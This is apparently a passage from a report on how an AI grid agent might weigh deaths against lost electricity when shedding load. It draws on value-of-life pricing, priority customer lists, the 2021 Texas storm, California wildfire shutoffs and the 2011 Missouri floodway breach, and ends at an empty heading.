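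People may also object to collective risks, where one event that nobody can influence decides the fate of a whole group. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, distinguishes this aversion from an aversion to large death tolls. A thousand drivers who each run a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying have the same expected deaths as a thousand neighbors of a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them all. Someone might prefer the drivers' risk because each driver has some control over it. She argues that the aversion to collective risks may be easier to defend, since it does not imply that a life is worth more when others are lost in the same event. However, the standard theory of rational choice cannot account for this aversion, because it evaluates only outcomes.

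This preference gives little guidance on a power grid, because residents have as little control over which district the agent cuts off as over whether a power plant trips when reserves are low.

People also answer differently as citizens than as customers. In a second British study reported by Chilton and colleagues, people judged public safety programs that would prevent 10, 15, 25 or 50 deaths. They gave priority to victims who were under 40, were not to blame or would die after years of suffering. They strongly favored preventing rail deaths over drivers' deaths, but the drivers in the study were at fault. When a statistical estimate removed the effect of blame, the preference for preventing rail deaths fell to 1.16 to 1. Much of the public's apparent preference for preventing disasters may therefore be sympathy for blameless victims, and a ventilator user in option A is as blameless as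 anyone in option B.

### Experiments on identified victims

The evidence that people care more about identified victims comes largely from charity experiments. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people five dollars to fill in a survey and then asked them to donate to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about a seven-year-old girl named Rokia gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics gave $1.14.

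The effect has not held up well. *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) pooled the existing studies and found an average correlation of only 0.05. The effect was clearest when people saw a photograph of a single poor child. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) repeated the Rokia experiment online with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

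A different experiment comes closer to a grid operator's position. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) had people share money with someone who had lost theirs. Participants gave more if they had already drawn the loser's number than if they were about to draw it, although they learned nothing about the person from the number. If this holds for power cuts, operators would find it harder to cut off a district after a lottery has chosen it than to approve the lottery beforehand. This is a reason to expect human operators to override the agent, but not much of a reason to build the same reluctance into it. The moral case for protecting people at concentrated risk does not depend on that reluctance.

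### The price of an hour without power

To compare deaths with lost electricity, the agent also needs the value of lost load, which is the estimated cost to customers of each unit of electricity not supplied. The unit is usually one megawatt-hour, enough to supply 1,000 people for an hour if each uses a kilowatt.

Economists measure the value of lost load, the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour not supplied, in three main ways. They survey customers about what an outage would cost them or what they would pay to avoid it, divide a region's economic output by the electricity it uses, or look at what companies spend on backup generators. Texas regulators adopted a value of $35,000 per megawatt-hour in 2024, after a customer survey by the Brattle Group for ERCOT. *The Value of Lost Load (VoLL) for Electricity in Great Britain* (London Economics, 2013) estimated about £17,000 per megawatt-hour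 for winter peaks.

The British figure is based on how much money customers would demand to accept an outage, which is much more than they would pay to avoid one. Since the value of a statistical life (VSL) normally measures what people would pay, combining the two figures overstates the harm of inconvenience relative to death.

The cost per hour of an outage also depends on how long it lasts. Sullivan, Schellenberg and Blundell (2015), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, combined 34 surveys by American utilities. The average household put the cost of a 30-minute outage at about $4.50 and of an eight-hour outage at about $17. The longer outage lasts 16 times as long but costs less than four times as much. Rotating a cut through many districts can therefore cost more than leaving one district dark, even if the number of person-hours without power is the same.

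### Pricing the three options

At DOT's $14.2 million per life, the 0.2 expected deaths in option A cost $2.84 million, or $71,000 for each of the forty people on medical equipment. The 0.15 expected deaths in option B cost $2.13 million, or 53 cents for each resident. The expected deaths in option C cost $0.28 million, or $710 for each of the 400 people at risk.

To value the lost electricity, we assume that each person uses one kilowatt, including a share of the use by shops and offices, and that a regional blackout lasts 12 hours. Options A and C then leave 120 megawatt-hours unsupplied, and option B leaves an expected 24. At the Texas value, this adds $4.2 million to A and C, and $0.84 million to B. The table gives the totals in millions of dollars, then shows them with one assumption doubled at a time.

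| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | B |
| VSL of $28.4 million | 9.9 | 5.1 | 4.8 | C |
| Lost load at $70,000 per megawatt-hour | 11.2 | 3.8 | 8.7 | B |
| Blackout chance of 1 in 1,000 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 | C |
| 600 deaths in a blackout | 7.0 | 5.1 | 4.5 | C |
| Blackout of 24 hours, same deaths | 7.0 | 3.8 | 4.5 | B |
| Double the risk to ventilator users in A and C | 9.9 | 3.0 | 4.8 | B |
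| Short cuts cost twice as much per unit | 7.0 | 3.0 | 8.7 | B |

Counting lost electricity as well as deaths switches the agent from C to B, although B has more than seven times as many expected deaths. Doubling any one of the VSL, the chance of a blackout or the blackout's death toll switches it back to C. All three changes are well within the range of error, as the gap between the American and British values shows. With British values, the case for B is stronger, at a cost of roughly £0.8 million against £2.1 million for C, because a lower VSL gives inconvenience more relative weight.

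If short power cuts cost twice as much per unit, C becomes more expensive than A. An agent that minimized this total and could not use B would then black out one district for six hours rather than share the cut among ten, even though blacking out one district would cause ten times as many expected deaths.

These results should make a designer suspicious of the prices. If each person uses one kilowatt, the Texas value is $35 for each person-hour without power. A VSL of $14.2 million, spread over 40 years of remaining life, is about $40 an hour. The two official figures therefore imply that an hour without power is nearly as bad as losing an hour of life. Hardly anyone would accept that about losing power to their own lights. The Texas figure is so high largely because it includes the losses of businesses.

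If the agent counts only household inconvenience, valued at the $6,000 per megawatt-hour that American households report for a half-hour outage, C costs $1.0 million, B $2.3 million and A $3.6 million. So the choice between B and C depends mainly on whether lost business may be weighed against a death. Scanlon would probably exclude lost business as irrelevant. A full aggregator would count it, but would want to know how much of it customers make up the next day.

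The prices are more stable between A and B. Counting lost load at the Texas value raises the break-even chance of a blackout from 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 840.

### What the price leaves out

A VSL gives the same total however the risk is distributed. Option A would cost $2.84 million in deaths whether 4 million people each faced a 1 in 20 million chance of dying or one person faced a 1 in 5 chance. A certain death adds only $14.2 million to the total, so a large enough business loss could always justify it. EPA acknowledges that a benefit-cost test ignores the distribution of gains and losses and needs to be considered alongside other information. Because the method doesn't limit how much risk one person may have to bear, an agent that used these prices would need a separate limit on individual risk, or at least something like the British disproportion factors, which put a higher price on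 safety as a person's risk increases.

The test also doesn't require the losers' consent. A policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but the winners don't have to pay, and people who die can't be compensated. Linnerooth-Buyer points out that what people would pay to avoid a risk can differ greatly from what they would demand to accept it. A person facing certain death can pay no more than she owns to avoid it, but might refuse any sum to accept it. The gap matters little for tiny risks but grows with the risk, so economists can justify using willingness to pay alone only for very small changes in risk.

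Option A imposes a 1 in 200 risk of death in one evening, whereas EPA's rules typically change a person's risk by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. The $71,000 is scaled up from the extra wages workers receive for taking small risks, and few of those workers ever faced a risk this large. A utility could find out whether $71,000 is enough by offering it to each of the forty people. If most refused, the utility could hardly claim that the price reflected their preferences.

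People with less money offer less for the same safety, so a VSL based on each person's own payments would put a lower price on the lives of the poor. American agencies avoid this by using one average for everyone, and they have mostly not varied the value by age either. The Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling the value for children, but economists criticized the proposal and the agency returned to a single value for all ages (Federal Register, 2026).

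Using a single value for every death especially protects people on medical equipment, who may have fewer years left to live. Some governments instead price years of life, or years adjusted for health. If the average victim has 40 years left, $14.2 million comes to $355,000 a year, and the death of someone with five years left costs $1.8 million. If all forty people in option A had five years left, the deaths would cost $0.36 million instead of $2.84 million. British departments use different units, and *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* (2026) proposes a framework for making their values consistent. Until departments agree, whoever chooses the unit for an agent may be deciding how much weight it gives to a ventilator user's death.

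### Weighting by income or disadvantage

Distributional weights are a proposed remedy for the effect of income. They multiply each person's gains and losses by a factor that is higher for poorer people, because an extra dollar matters more to someone who has few. The British Treasury's appraisal manual, *The Green Book* (2026), includes distributional effects in its definition of social value. Its 2022 edition described a weight of this form:

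(median income / person's income)^1.3

Someone with half the median income gets a weight of about 2.5, and someone with a quarter of it gets about 6. In 2023, the White House budget office allowed American agencies to use similar weights, with an exponent of 1.4, but the Trump administration withdrew that guidance in early 2025.

Weights could change which district loses power. Suppose the agent must cut off one of two districts of equal size. Households in the first have the median income and would each pay $20 to avoid the outage. Households in the second have half that income and would each pay $10. An agent that minimized unweighted losses would cut off the second district every time. With weights, each household's loss in the second district counts as about $25, so the agent would cut off the first.

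The agent can go wrong by applying the same weight to deaths, because a uniform VSL already values the deaths of poor and rich people equally. Multiplying it by 2.5 would make one poor person's death count as much as two and a half deaths at the median income, which few supporters of income weights intend. The agent should instead apply the weights to losses measured by what each person would pay, such as lost load, or to a VSL that varies with income.

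Other weights adjust for disadvantages unrelated to money. NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund, multiplies health gains by 1.2 or 1.7 when a disease is especially severe. A utility could treat dependence on a ventilator in the same way. A weight of 1.7 on every death in the winter shortage case would bring B to $4.5 million and C to $4.7 million, close enough that the choice would depend on the rounding. The weight would do little to help the forty people in option A when it is compared with option B, because many of the blackout's victims would probably get the same weight.

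## How governments and utilities rank what must stay on

In a shortage, operators usually work from lists drawn up in advance and rarely put a price on deaths or lost load. Governments list the infrastructure whose loss would do the most damage, mainly to decide what to guard and regulate. Utilities keep separate lists of the customers they will spare when they shed load. An infrastructure agent would probably inherit both kinds of list, although neither was written to settle a choice like the one between options A and B.

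### National lists

The European Union's *CER directive* (2022) requires governments to name the "critical entities" whose failure would significantly disrupt an essential service. To judge significance, officials consider how many people use the service, how far other sectors depend on it, how severe and long-lasting the effects could be, and the entity's market share. They also consider the area affected and whether anyone else could supply the service. The directive doesn't set weights for these criteria, so two governments could reasonably rank the same company differently. It gives governments until July 17, 2026 to name their critical entities, and the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on applying the criteria.

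In 2010, Britain's Cabinet Office published a criticality scale that ranks infrastructure from 0 to 5 by the damage its loss would do. Losing a category 2 asset would disrupt service to tens of thousands of people, and losing a category 4 asset could affect millions. Category 5 is for losses that would be catastrophic for the whole country. The district in option A would fall in category 2 and the region in category 4. But the scale doesn't account for how likely a loss is, so an agent that compared only categories would treat a 1 in 2,000 chance of a regional blackout as a certainty.

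British officials have since developed a more detailed method, the Criticalities Process, and a database for its results, the CNI Knowledge Base. The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity center, says they did so because infrastructure had become more interdependent, which made its risks harder to understand and manage.

The United States started by listing places. By 2006, its National Asset Database had 77,069 entries, ranging from nuclear plants to petting zoos, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations one by one. A later, classified list was stricter, rating assets by possible deaths, economic loss, length of evacuation and effect on national security. It contained 1,404 assets in May 2021.

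Officials and companies told government auditors that this priority list was of little use. One complaint, directly relevant to power grids, was that the thresholds applied to one asset at a time. A storm that hit hundreds of small sites could therefore be a national disaster even if none of them qualified for the list.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, took another approach in 2019 and published a set of 55 national critical functions, such as generating electricity and supplying water. Focusing on functions encourages planners to keep a service going by any available means, and the same substation can be critical on one day and dispensable on another. The functions are not ranked, so the set can help an analyst trace dependencies, but a dispatcher cannot use it to decide what to cut first. In 2024, a presidential memorandum also required CISA to list "systemically important entities",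 which are organizations whose failure could cause cascading harm across the country.

By 2026, the institutions behind these American lists were weaker. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security abolished the council through which companies and officials had shared information confidentially, and the White House wants states to take over more of the work. Montgomery (2026) told a House subcommittee that CISA was operating at less than half its capacity. An agent that relied on a federal list would need to check who still updates it.

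These national tests add up users, money and deaths, so they are suited to preventing systemic harm, but none of them measures how badly any one person would suffer.

### Whom utilities spare

Customer lists come closer to that question. Britain's Electricity Supply Emergency Code divides customers into 18 lettered groups, which lose power in turn for three hours at a time. Each group is off for three hours in every 54 if one group is disconnected at a time, and for three hours in every nine if six are.

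| | Britain | Texas | California (Pacific Gas and Electric) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that stay on | Major hospitals and other protected sites, where the network allows it | Hospitals, police and fire stations, critical water works, registered industrial sites | Hospitals, police and fire stations, other essential services |
| Patients on medical equipment at home | Extra help, no exemption | A special status, no guarantee of power | Extra notice, no exemption |
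| Everyone else | Lettered groups take turns | Each utility rotates its circuits | Numbered blocks take turns |

Texas distinguishes "critical care" customers, who need an electric device to stay alive, from "chronic condition" customers, who need electricity to prevent a serious decline in their health. The state's definition of critical loads includes homes with life-sustaining equipment, but the state warns patients on the application form that registering does not guarantee uninterrupted power and that they should arrange their own backup.

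So none of the three systems would forbid option A. A hospital in the district would keep its power, but the forty people on ventilators could lose theirs. Where rotation is possible, the systems favor it, and therefore option C. Where it isn't, the lists don't help the agent choose between A and B, because they rank customers and B disconnects nobody.

### Why counting customers is not enough

Suppose an agent has to cut 5 megawatts (MW) of demand and can disconnect either 5,000 people or one compressor that pushes gas through a pipeline. If the compressor feeds power plants that generate 200 MW, disconnecting it removes 5 MW of demand and 200 MW of supply, which makes the shortage 195 MW worse. An agent that only counted customers would still choose the compressor, because it counts as a single customer.

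A few such mistakes can defeat load shedding. If every 1,000 MW of cuts includes one of these compressors, each 1,000 MW cut also removes 200 MW of generation, so the operator has to cut 1,250 MW to close a 1,000 MW gap. With five compressors in every 1,000 MW, generation falls as fast as demand and no amount of cutting closes the gap, even though the five use only 25 MW, or 2.5 percent of the load cut.

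Dependency analysis is meant to show what else will fail when a circuit is cut. For each circuit, engineers record what equipment it supplies, which other services need that equipment, whether the equipment has backup power, and how soon the effects of losing it would appear. Before making a cut, the agent removes the circuit from a model of the grid, then removes whatever would fail as a result, and repeats this until nothing else fails. It then checks whether the power shortage has shrunk.

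Pipelines hold some gas in reserve, so a plant may keep running for hours after its compressor stops. This delay matters especially for software that learns from experience. An agent that judged each cut by its effects over the next ten minutes would record 5 MW of relief and learn to disconnect compressors.

Backup equipment causes a different problem. If either of two compressors can carry all the gas, cutting power to one is harmless, but cutting power to both removes 10 MW of demand and 200 MW of supply. A list that rates assets individually would give each compressor a low priority. The agent has to test combinations of cuts, but there are far too many to test them all, so engineers need to mark the pairs that back each other up.

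Priority lists for different services can also conflict. In a severe gas shortage, Britain's emergency procedures would stop gas to large industrial users, including power stations. The Record reports that this could lead to rolling power cuts. The procedures protect household gas to keep people warm, but a gas boiler usually needs electricity to run.

Dependency maps also go out of date. Wired-Gov's *Mass Criticality* (2026) argues that more and more ordinary components are becoming critical unnoticed as digital systems grow more interdependent. For example, a utility could map every compressor correctly and still miss the phone network that carries commands to its switches.

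### The Texas winter storm of February 2021

Texas had a list of priority customers when an arctic front arrived in February 2021. The best account of how well the list worked is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable to ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid. That was nearly half of ERCOT's record winter demand.

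The grid came within minutes of possible collapse. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls below its normal 60 hertz. ERCOT ordered cuts of 1,000 MW at 1:20 a.m. on February 15 and another 1,000 MW at 1:45, but plants kept failing. At 1:51, the frequency dropped below 59.4 hertz, a level at which many generators disconnect after nine minutes to prevent damage. ERCOT ordered 6,500 MW of further cuts between 1:50 and 1:55, and the frequency recovered after 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed below 59.4 hertz for nine minutes, about 17,000 MW more generation would have shut off, which could have blacked out the whole ERCOT grid.

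By that evening, ERCOT had ordered 20,000 MW of cuts. The combined cuts across Texas and its neighbors were the largest controlled load shedding in US history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days.

Utilities had planned to rotate much smaller cuts, and the priority list left them few circuits to rotate. At the peak, they had to cut about 28 percent of demand. They also had to reserve at least 25 percent for relays that cut power automatically if the frequency collapses, and keep power on for circuits with hospitals and other critical customers. If the critical circuits carried 30 percent of demand, the 28 percent would have to come from the remaining 45 percent, and each of those circuits would be off for about 15 hours a day. Some utilities cut circuits reserved for the relays, which weakened the last defense against a blackout.

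Most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the critical list, so utilities cut power to some of the sites that supplied fuel to the plants they were trying to keep running. A gas company had to notify its local utility to get protection, and ERCOT, which ordered the cuts, did not know which sites were critical. One official form excluded "field services", which may have discouraged gas producers from applying. A federal report on a similar freeze in 2011 had already recommended that utilities review which gas facilities were critical.

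This mistake was not the main cause of the blackout, and a perfect list would not have prevented the shortage. Freezing and other weather problems caused 58 percent of the fall in gas production during the storm, while loss of power caused 21.5 or 23.5 percent (the report gives both figures). Ice on the lines, not deliberate cuts, caused some of that power loss, but nobody knows how much. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60 percent had already failed or lost output before ERCOT ordered any cuts. The feedback did occur, and the share of gas-processing losses caused by power failures rose from 15 percent on February 14 to 21 percent on February 17.

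At least 210 people died, most of them in connection with the outages. They died of hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse. Carbon monoxide killed a mother and her seven-year-old daughter, and an 11-year-old boy in his bed. A grandmother and three children died in a house fire while using a fireplace to keep warm. A planner could hardly have predicted these deaths from a register of ventilator users. The winter shortage case puts only ventilator users at risk because the cut lasts six hours. An agent planning a cut that might last for days in freezing weather would have to count everyone in the district as at risk.

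Even facilities on the list could lose power. After the city of Denton lost its gas supply, it cut electricity to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

### What Texas changed

Senate Bill 3, which Texas enacted in June 2021, created a committee to map the electricity supply chain and update the map every year. It required the state's electricity and oil and gas regulators to write rules for designating gas facilities as critical. It also requires utilities to tell customers how to apply for critical care status and provides for load-shedding drills every summer and winter. These measures deal with most of what went wrong with the list in 2021.

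The law also allows critical status only for gas facilities that have prepared to operate in severe weather. This gives companies a reason to protect their equipment, and it avoids wasting power on compressors that will freeze anyway. But an unprepared compressor may still be running when the shortage begins, and cutting its power would stop the plants it feeds. An agent should therefore use the dependency map to decide which compressors to keep on, whatever their legal status.

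### Disconnecting data centers first

Grid operators can also list customers to cut first. Texas took a step in this direction in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which mainly concerns data centers and other users of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 need equipment that allows them to be cut off during load shedding. In an emergency, ERCOT can also tell large users to reduce demand or switch to backup generators. The law exempts critical gas facilities and critical industrial customers. The law applies only to new connections, so it covered few sites in 2026. But during a winter storm that January, the US Department of Energy used separate emergency powers to let ERCOT and some other grid operators call on backup generators at data centers.

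Such a rule could make the winter shortage case easy to resolve. At one kilowatt per person, the shortage is only 20 MW. A 75 MW data center could cover it by cutting its demand by 27 percent for six hours, and nobody on a ventilator would lose power. Some computing would be delayed, or the center would burn some diesel if it ran its generators. On almost any of the moral views above, an agent should prefer this to all three options.

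The exception is a data center that runs something people's lives depend on, such as an emergency call system. Britain classed data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, partly to protect them during outages, according to IET's *UK elevates data centres to critical infrastructure status for stronger cyber defences*. So a data center could be among the first customers to lose power in Texas but part of a protected sector in Britain. Both policies can make sense, because one building may train AI models while another holds hospital records. An agent would need to know what each center can pause, but owners have an incentive to exaggerate how much must stay on.

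### What a ranking leaves to the agent

A good list stops an agent from cutting off a hospital to save a shopping mall, and it lets people argue about priorities before an emergency. But most customers have no special status. If 150 of the region's 200 districts are tied at the bottom of the list, the agent still has to choose among them. A running risk budget for each household would break these ties more fairly than a fixed rule such as alphabetical order.

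Rankings also don't show how much more important one customer is than another. If a compressor ranks above a clinic, an agent that has to cut one of them should spare the compressor. But the agent can't decide from the ranking alone whether to spare one compressor or ten clinics. For that it must estimate the harm each cut would do, which brings back the difficulties of pricing and aggregating harm.

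Incomplete medical registers cause errors that are harder to notice. Suppose district 1 has 40 people on ventilators but only 20 have registered, while all 30 in district 2 have. If a power cut gives each of them a 1 in 200 chance of dying, an agent that trusted the register would expect 0.1 deaths from cutting power to district 1 and 0.15 from cutting it to district 2. It would choose district 1, where the true expected number of deaths is 0.2. People are probably less likely to register if they are poor, have recently moved or don't speak the language of the form, so the agent would keep cutting power to the places where they live.

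Old entries distort the choice too. An address can stay protected after the patient has died or moved away, and in Texas critical care status lapses after two years unless the patient renews it. A utility can reduce both errors by comparing its register with other data, such as the US health department's emPOWER map, which shows how many Medicare patients in each ZIP code rely on electric medical equipment. The map leaves out people who aren't on Medicare, but if it shows 40 patients in a district where the register lists 20, the register is clearly missing people.

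Some people are protected only because of where the wires run. Pacific Gas and Electric puts circuits that serve essential customers in a block that it normally leaves out of rotating outages, so a household near a hospital may never lose power in one. If 60 of the region's 200 districts were exempt for this reason, the other 140 would each take 43 percent more cuts than under equal rotation. With a limit of two cuts a year per district, the region could cover 28 shortages a year instead of 40.

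Everyone therefore has a reason to want a place on the list. The Congressional Research Service reports that when CISA issued advisory guidelines on essential workers in 2020, some business leaders cited them as grounds for exemption from local pandemic closures. Each new exemption from power cuts shifts more of the cuts onto customers who aren't exempt, so utilities should publish how much of their load they have exempted, even if security requires them to keep the sites secret.

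Better switches would remove part of the problem. A remotely controlled switch beyond the hospital lets a utility keep the hospital on and include the rest of the circuit in the rotation. Many modern meters can disconnect single homes. In a slow shortage like the winter case, the agent could leave the circuit live, disconnect most of the district's meters and keep power on for the forty people on ventilators. That would prevent nearly all of the 0.2 expected deaths in option A, if the register was accurate. Disconnecting individual meters would be too slow in an emergency like the one in Texas, where operators had to switch off whole circuits to cut thousands of megawatts within minutes.

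## Past decisions to harm a few to protect many

Operators in Texas cut off some people's power because there wasn't enough electricity for everyone. Elsewhere, people have deliberately harmed some people before anything had failed, to prevent something worse. California utilities switch off power lines in dry, windy weather so that the lines can't start a fire. In May 2011, an American general flooded 130,000 acres of Missouri farmland to relieve pressure on levees that protected other places. Both decisions followed rules that officials had written in advance, and both led to long arguments about whether the harm was necessary and who should pay for it.

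### Cutting power before a fire

A strong wind can throw a branch onto a live power line, and the sparks can set dry grass alight. A transmission line owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) started the Camp Fire of November 2018, which killed 85 people. PG&E had warned customers that it might cut their power that day, then decided against it.

By then, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed utilities to shut off lines when public safety required it. In its May 2019 guidelines, the commission told them to do so only as a last resort and to warn customers beforehand. But each utility decided for itself when the danger was great enough to justify a shutoff.

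In the week of October 7, 2019, PG&E cut power to more than 700,000 customers. The company told an emergency hearing that the shutoff may have prevented several wildfires (Anderson, 2019, *PG&E says abundance of caution influenced massive power shutoff*). Later that month, PG&E switched off local lines in part of Sonoma County but left on a transmission line that started the Kincade Fire. In late 2019, California's three big utilities together cut off more than 2.1 million customer accounts, according to Utility Dive.

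Some of the people most at risk got no warning. The CPUC penalized PG&E $106 million for breaking the commission's guidelines that fall. The company had failed to give advance notice to about 50,000 customers, and to about 1,100 customers in its program for people who need electricity for medical reasons. PG&E had already given customers $86 million in bill credits, which counted toward the penalty. The other $20 million went to more credits and a program that supplies portable batteries.

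Even the harm to identified people can be hard to count. A man in El Dorado County who used oxygen equipment died about 12 minutes after his power went off. The autopsy attributed his death to heart disease but could not establish whether he would have survived the day with the power on.

A report by the commission's staff faulted the utilities for giving too little thought to people with disabilities and similar needs. But RCRC, an association of rural counties, noted that the report did not address the main question of whether the shutoffs were reasonable, which staff said would take a far more extensive inquiry. In June 2021, the commission found that all three utilities had failed to follow its guidelines in many of the 2019 shutoffs (CPUC, 2021). Lake County News' *CPUC faults utilities for failing to protect public safety* reports that the commission ordered them to give up the revenue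 from electricity they don't sell during future shutoffs until they show they have improved how they identify, weigh and report harm to the public.

That order gives utilities only a weak reason to hesitate. A household that uses an average of one kilowatt buys about $7 of electricity a day at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The American households in the Berkeley surveys put the cost of losing power for eight hours at about $17.

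### The calculation utilities now report

Utilities have to report to the commission after each shutoff, and the reports include a comparison of the fire risk with the harm of cutting power. Southern California Edison's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 26, 2026 De-Energization Event* (2026) is one recent example. Another, in which PG&E (2026) covered a shutoff on July 15, runs to more than 80 pages. Utilities have usually presented the comparison as a ratio for each circuit:

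(chance that the line starts a fire × harm the fire would do) / harm from the outage

A ratio above 1 favors cutting the power. A utility can price deaths on both sides with a value of a statistical life.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a windy day brings a 1 in 10,000 chance that a circuit's power line starts a fire that does $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million. Cutting the power for the day would cost each of the circuit's 2,000 customers $250, or $500,000 in total. The ratio of expected fire harm to outage harm is 2, so the utility should cut the power.

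Now suppose ten people on the circuit rely on medical equipment and each has a 1 in 200 chance of dying in the outage. That adds 0.05 expected deaths, worth $710,000 at the Department of Transportation's value. The ratio falls to 0.83, so the power should stay on. If the utility gives each of the ten a $2,000 battery that removes the risk, the ratio rises to 1.9.

In this example, ten people bear 59 percent of the harm from the outage. The utility would miss this if it counted only customers and hours, which is why the commission's complaint about weighing harm mattered. But the ratio, like any dollar total, doesn't show how concentrated the harm is. If the chance of a fire were 1 in 5,000, the ratio would be 1.7 even without batteries, and the utility would cut the power.

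Estimates of the harm from a fire are at least as uncertain as estimates of the harm from an outage. PG&E's consequence table takes flame length and rate of spread from fire simulations, according to *Consideration of Extremes in Utility Risk Models* (2026), in which the state's Wildfire Safety Advisory Board examined whether such models represent realistic extreme fires. If a model leaves out the worst winds, the utility will underestimate the benefit of a shutoff on the days when it matters most.

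AI already plays a part in these decisions. PG&E's plans for the 2026 fire season included refining its AI to target areas of severe weather more precisely, so that each shutoff affects fewer people (PG&E, 2026). The company also had 13 small local grids that could keep critical community services running during an outage, which also reduces the number of people harmed.

### When the power stayed on

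The Eaton Fire, which began near Los Angeles on January 7, 2025, led to the opposite accusation. It killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings in and around Altadena. Southern California Edison had cut power to some local lines but not to its transmission lines in Eaton Canyon. Residents, Los Angeles County and the federal government sued the company. The federal suit, filed in September 2025, alleged negligence.

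Much of the attention has gone to a transmission line that Edison had not used for decades. Live lines nearby can induce a current in an idle one, and Edison acknowledged in 2025 that this might have started the fire. By the end of that year, investigators had not published an official cause, but Edison had begun offering payments to victims without waiting for a finding of fault.

Switching off a major transmission line can black out a large area, including its hospitals and water pumps, so a utility has good reason to demand stronger evidence of danger than it would for a local line. That reason doesn't apply to an idle line, because nobody would lose power if the utility grounded it properly or took it down. If the idle line did start the fire, the lesson is more about maintenance than about how to weigh fires against outages.

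The Advisory Board noted that an index of fire weather set record daily highs in January 2025. Models built on past weather would have had few such days to learn from.

### Flooding farms to lower a river

The Ohio River joins the Mississippi at Cairo, Illinois. The Birds Point–New Madrid floodway, a tract of farmland behind a levee, lies just downstream on the Missouri side. Congress authorized the floodway in 1928 so that engineers could breach the levee in an extreme flood and lower the rivers around Cairo. A second levee farther west stops the water from spreading beyond the tract.

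According to *Divine Providence*, a history of the floodway by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, the Corps used dynamite to open the floodway for the first time in 1937. Afterwards the Corps' chief, Edward Markham, concluded that no plan was satisfactory if it meant deliberately flooding people's homes, even if the government had paid for the right to do so. Congress kept the floodway but approved higher levees and new reservoirs, which were expected to reduce its use from about once in 17 years to once in 80.

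The government held flowage easements, which are rights to flood someone else's land, over most of the tract. Between 1968 and 1974, it bought modified easements for between $1 and $100 per parcel. Most of the earlier easements already covered the same land, so these payments were not all that owners received. Still, many later residents had never negotiated over the risk themselves.

The plan in force in 2011 dated from 1986 and tied each step to the height of the river at Cairo:

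| River height at Cairo | Step in the plan |
|---|---|
| 56 feet | Barges with explosives and equipment leave Memphis |
| 58 feet | The government may open the floodway early if levees show severe stress |
| 59 feet | Crews begin preparing the levee for the breach |
| 60 feet | Crews finish the preparations |
| Just below 61 feet, with a further rise forecast | Crews breach the levee on the commission president's order |

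Maj. Gen. Michael Walsh, the president of the Mississippi River Commission, had the authority to give that order. Col. Vernie Reichling commanded the crews that prepared the levee. Another general, John Peabody, controlled upstream reservoirs that could hold back some of the water.

Long before that, residents had challenged an earlier plan in court. In 1983, with a 60-foot flood forecast, a federal judge barred the Corps from breaching the levee under that plan. The flood never reached that height. An appeals court reversed the judge in 1984, holding that the law left the decision to the agency, so courts could not review it.

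### Eleven days in 2011

On April 21, a worst-case forecast put the river at 61.1 feet in early May. Peabody tried to avoid the need for a breach by storing more water upstream, including behind two dams that were under repair and had restricted water levels. His engineers were confident that the dams could take the extra water for a few weeks. To try to spare the farms, he accepted a small added risk for everyone below those dams, much as option B spares one district by operating with thin reserves.

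The storage helped, and on April 27 the official forecast fell from 61 feet to 60.5. But the levees were under more pressure than ever before. On the evening of April 28, an engineer in Cairo found a sand boil, a place where water forces its way under a levee and carries soil out with it. An uncontrolled boil can hollow out the ground until the levee collapses. About 40 people worked through the night to surround this one with a 10-foot-high wall of cinder.

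Walsh still had to decide when to load the explosives. Colleagues had told him that loading would not commit him to a breach, because crews could pump the mixture out. James Lloyd, who had helped develop the plan, warned him that pumping it out would take weeks or months, during which residents couldn't go home. Designers of an infrastructure agent can make the same mistake by treating a preparatory step as harmless because it is reversible in principle.

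Missouri sued to stop the breach and lost in three federal courts within days, ending at the Supreme Court. By May 1, the river had reached a record 61.1 feet and was still rising, according to the Southeast Missourian (2012). The next day's forecast was 63 feet. R.D. James, a member of the commission whose family owned land in the floodway, told Defense Media Network that he then realized a decision was imminent. Crews set off the explosives at 10:03 that night. The river near Cairo fell by nearly half a foot in the first hour, according to USGS's *New Madrid Floodway before and after breach*.

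The water covered farms and about 100 homes and destroyed Pinhook, a small Black farming community. The breach was meant to protect Cairo, with about 2,800 residents, and a levee whose failure would have flooded more than 2 million acres. By acreage alone, the breach was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that failure by more than about 6.5 percentage points.

Some critics objected to the decision itself and others to its delay. St. Louis Public Radio (2011) reported that Jo Ann Emerson, who represented the area in Congress, asked why the Corps had done hundreds of millions of dollars of damage if the river was going to rise again anyway. ProPublica concluded that delay and indecision had caused millions of dollars in avoidable damage. Walsh had said beforehand that his decision depended on conditions rather than a timetable. Waiting had value because the forecast might have kept falling,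 as it had on April 27, but it also kept every other levee under pressure for longer.

### Who pays for deliberate harm

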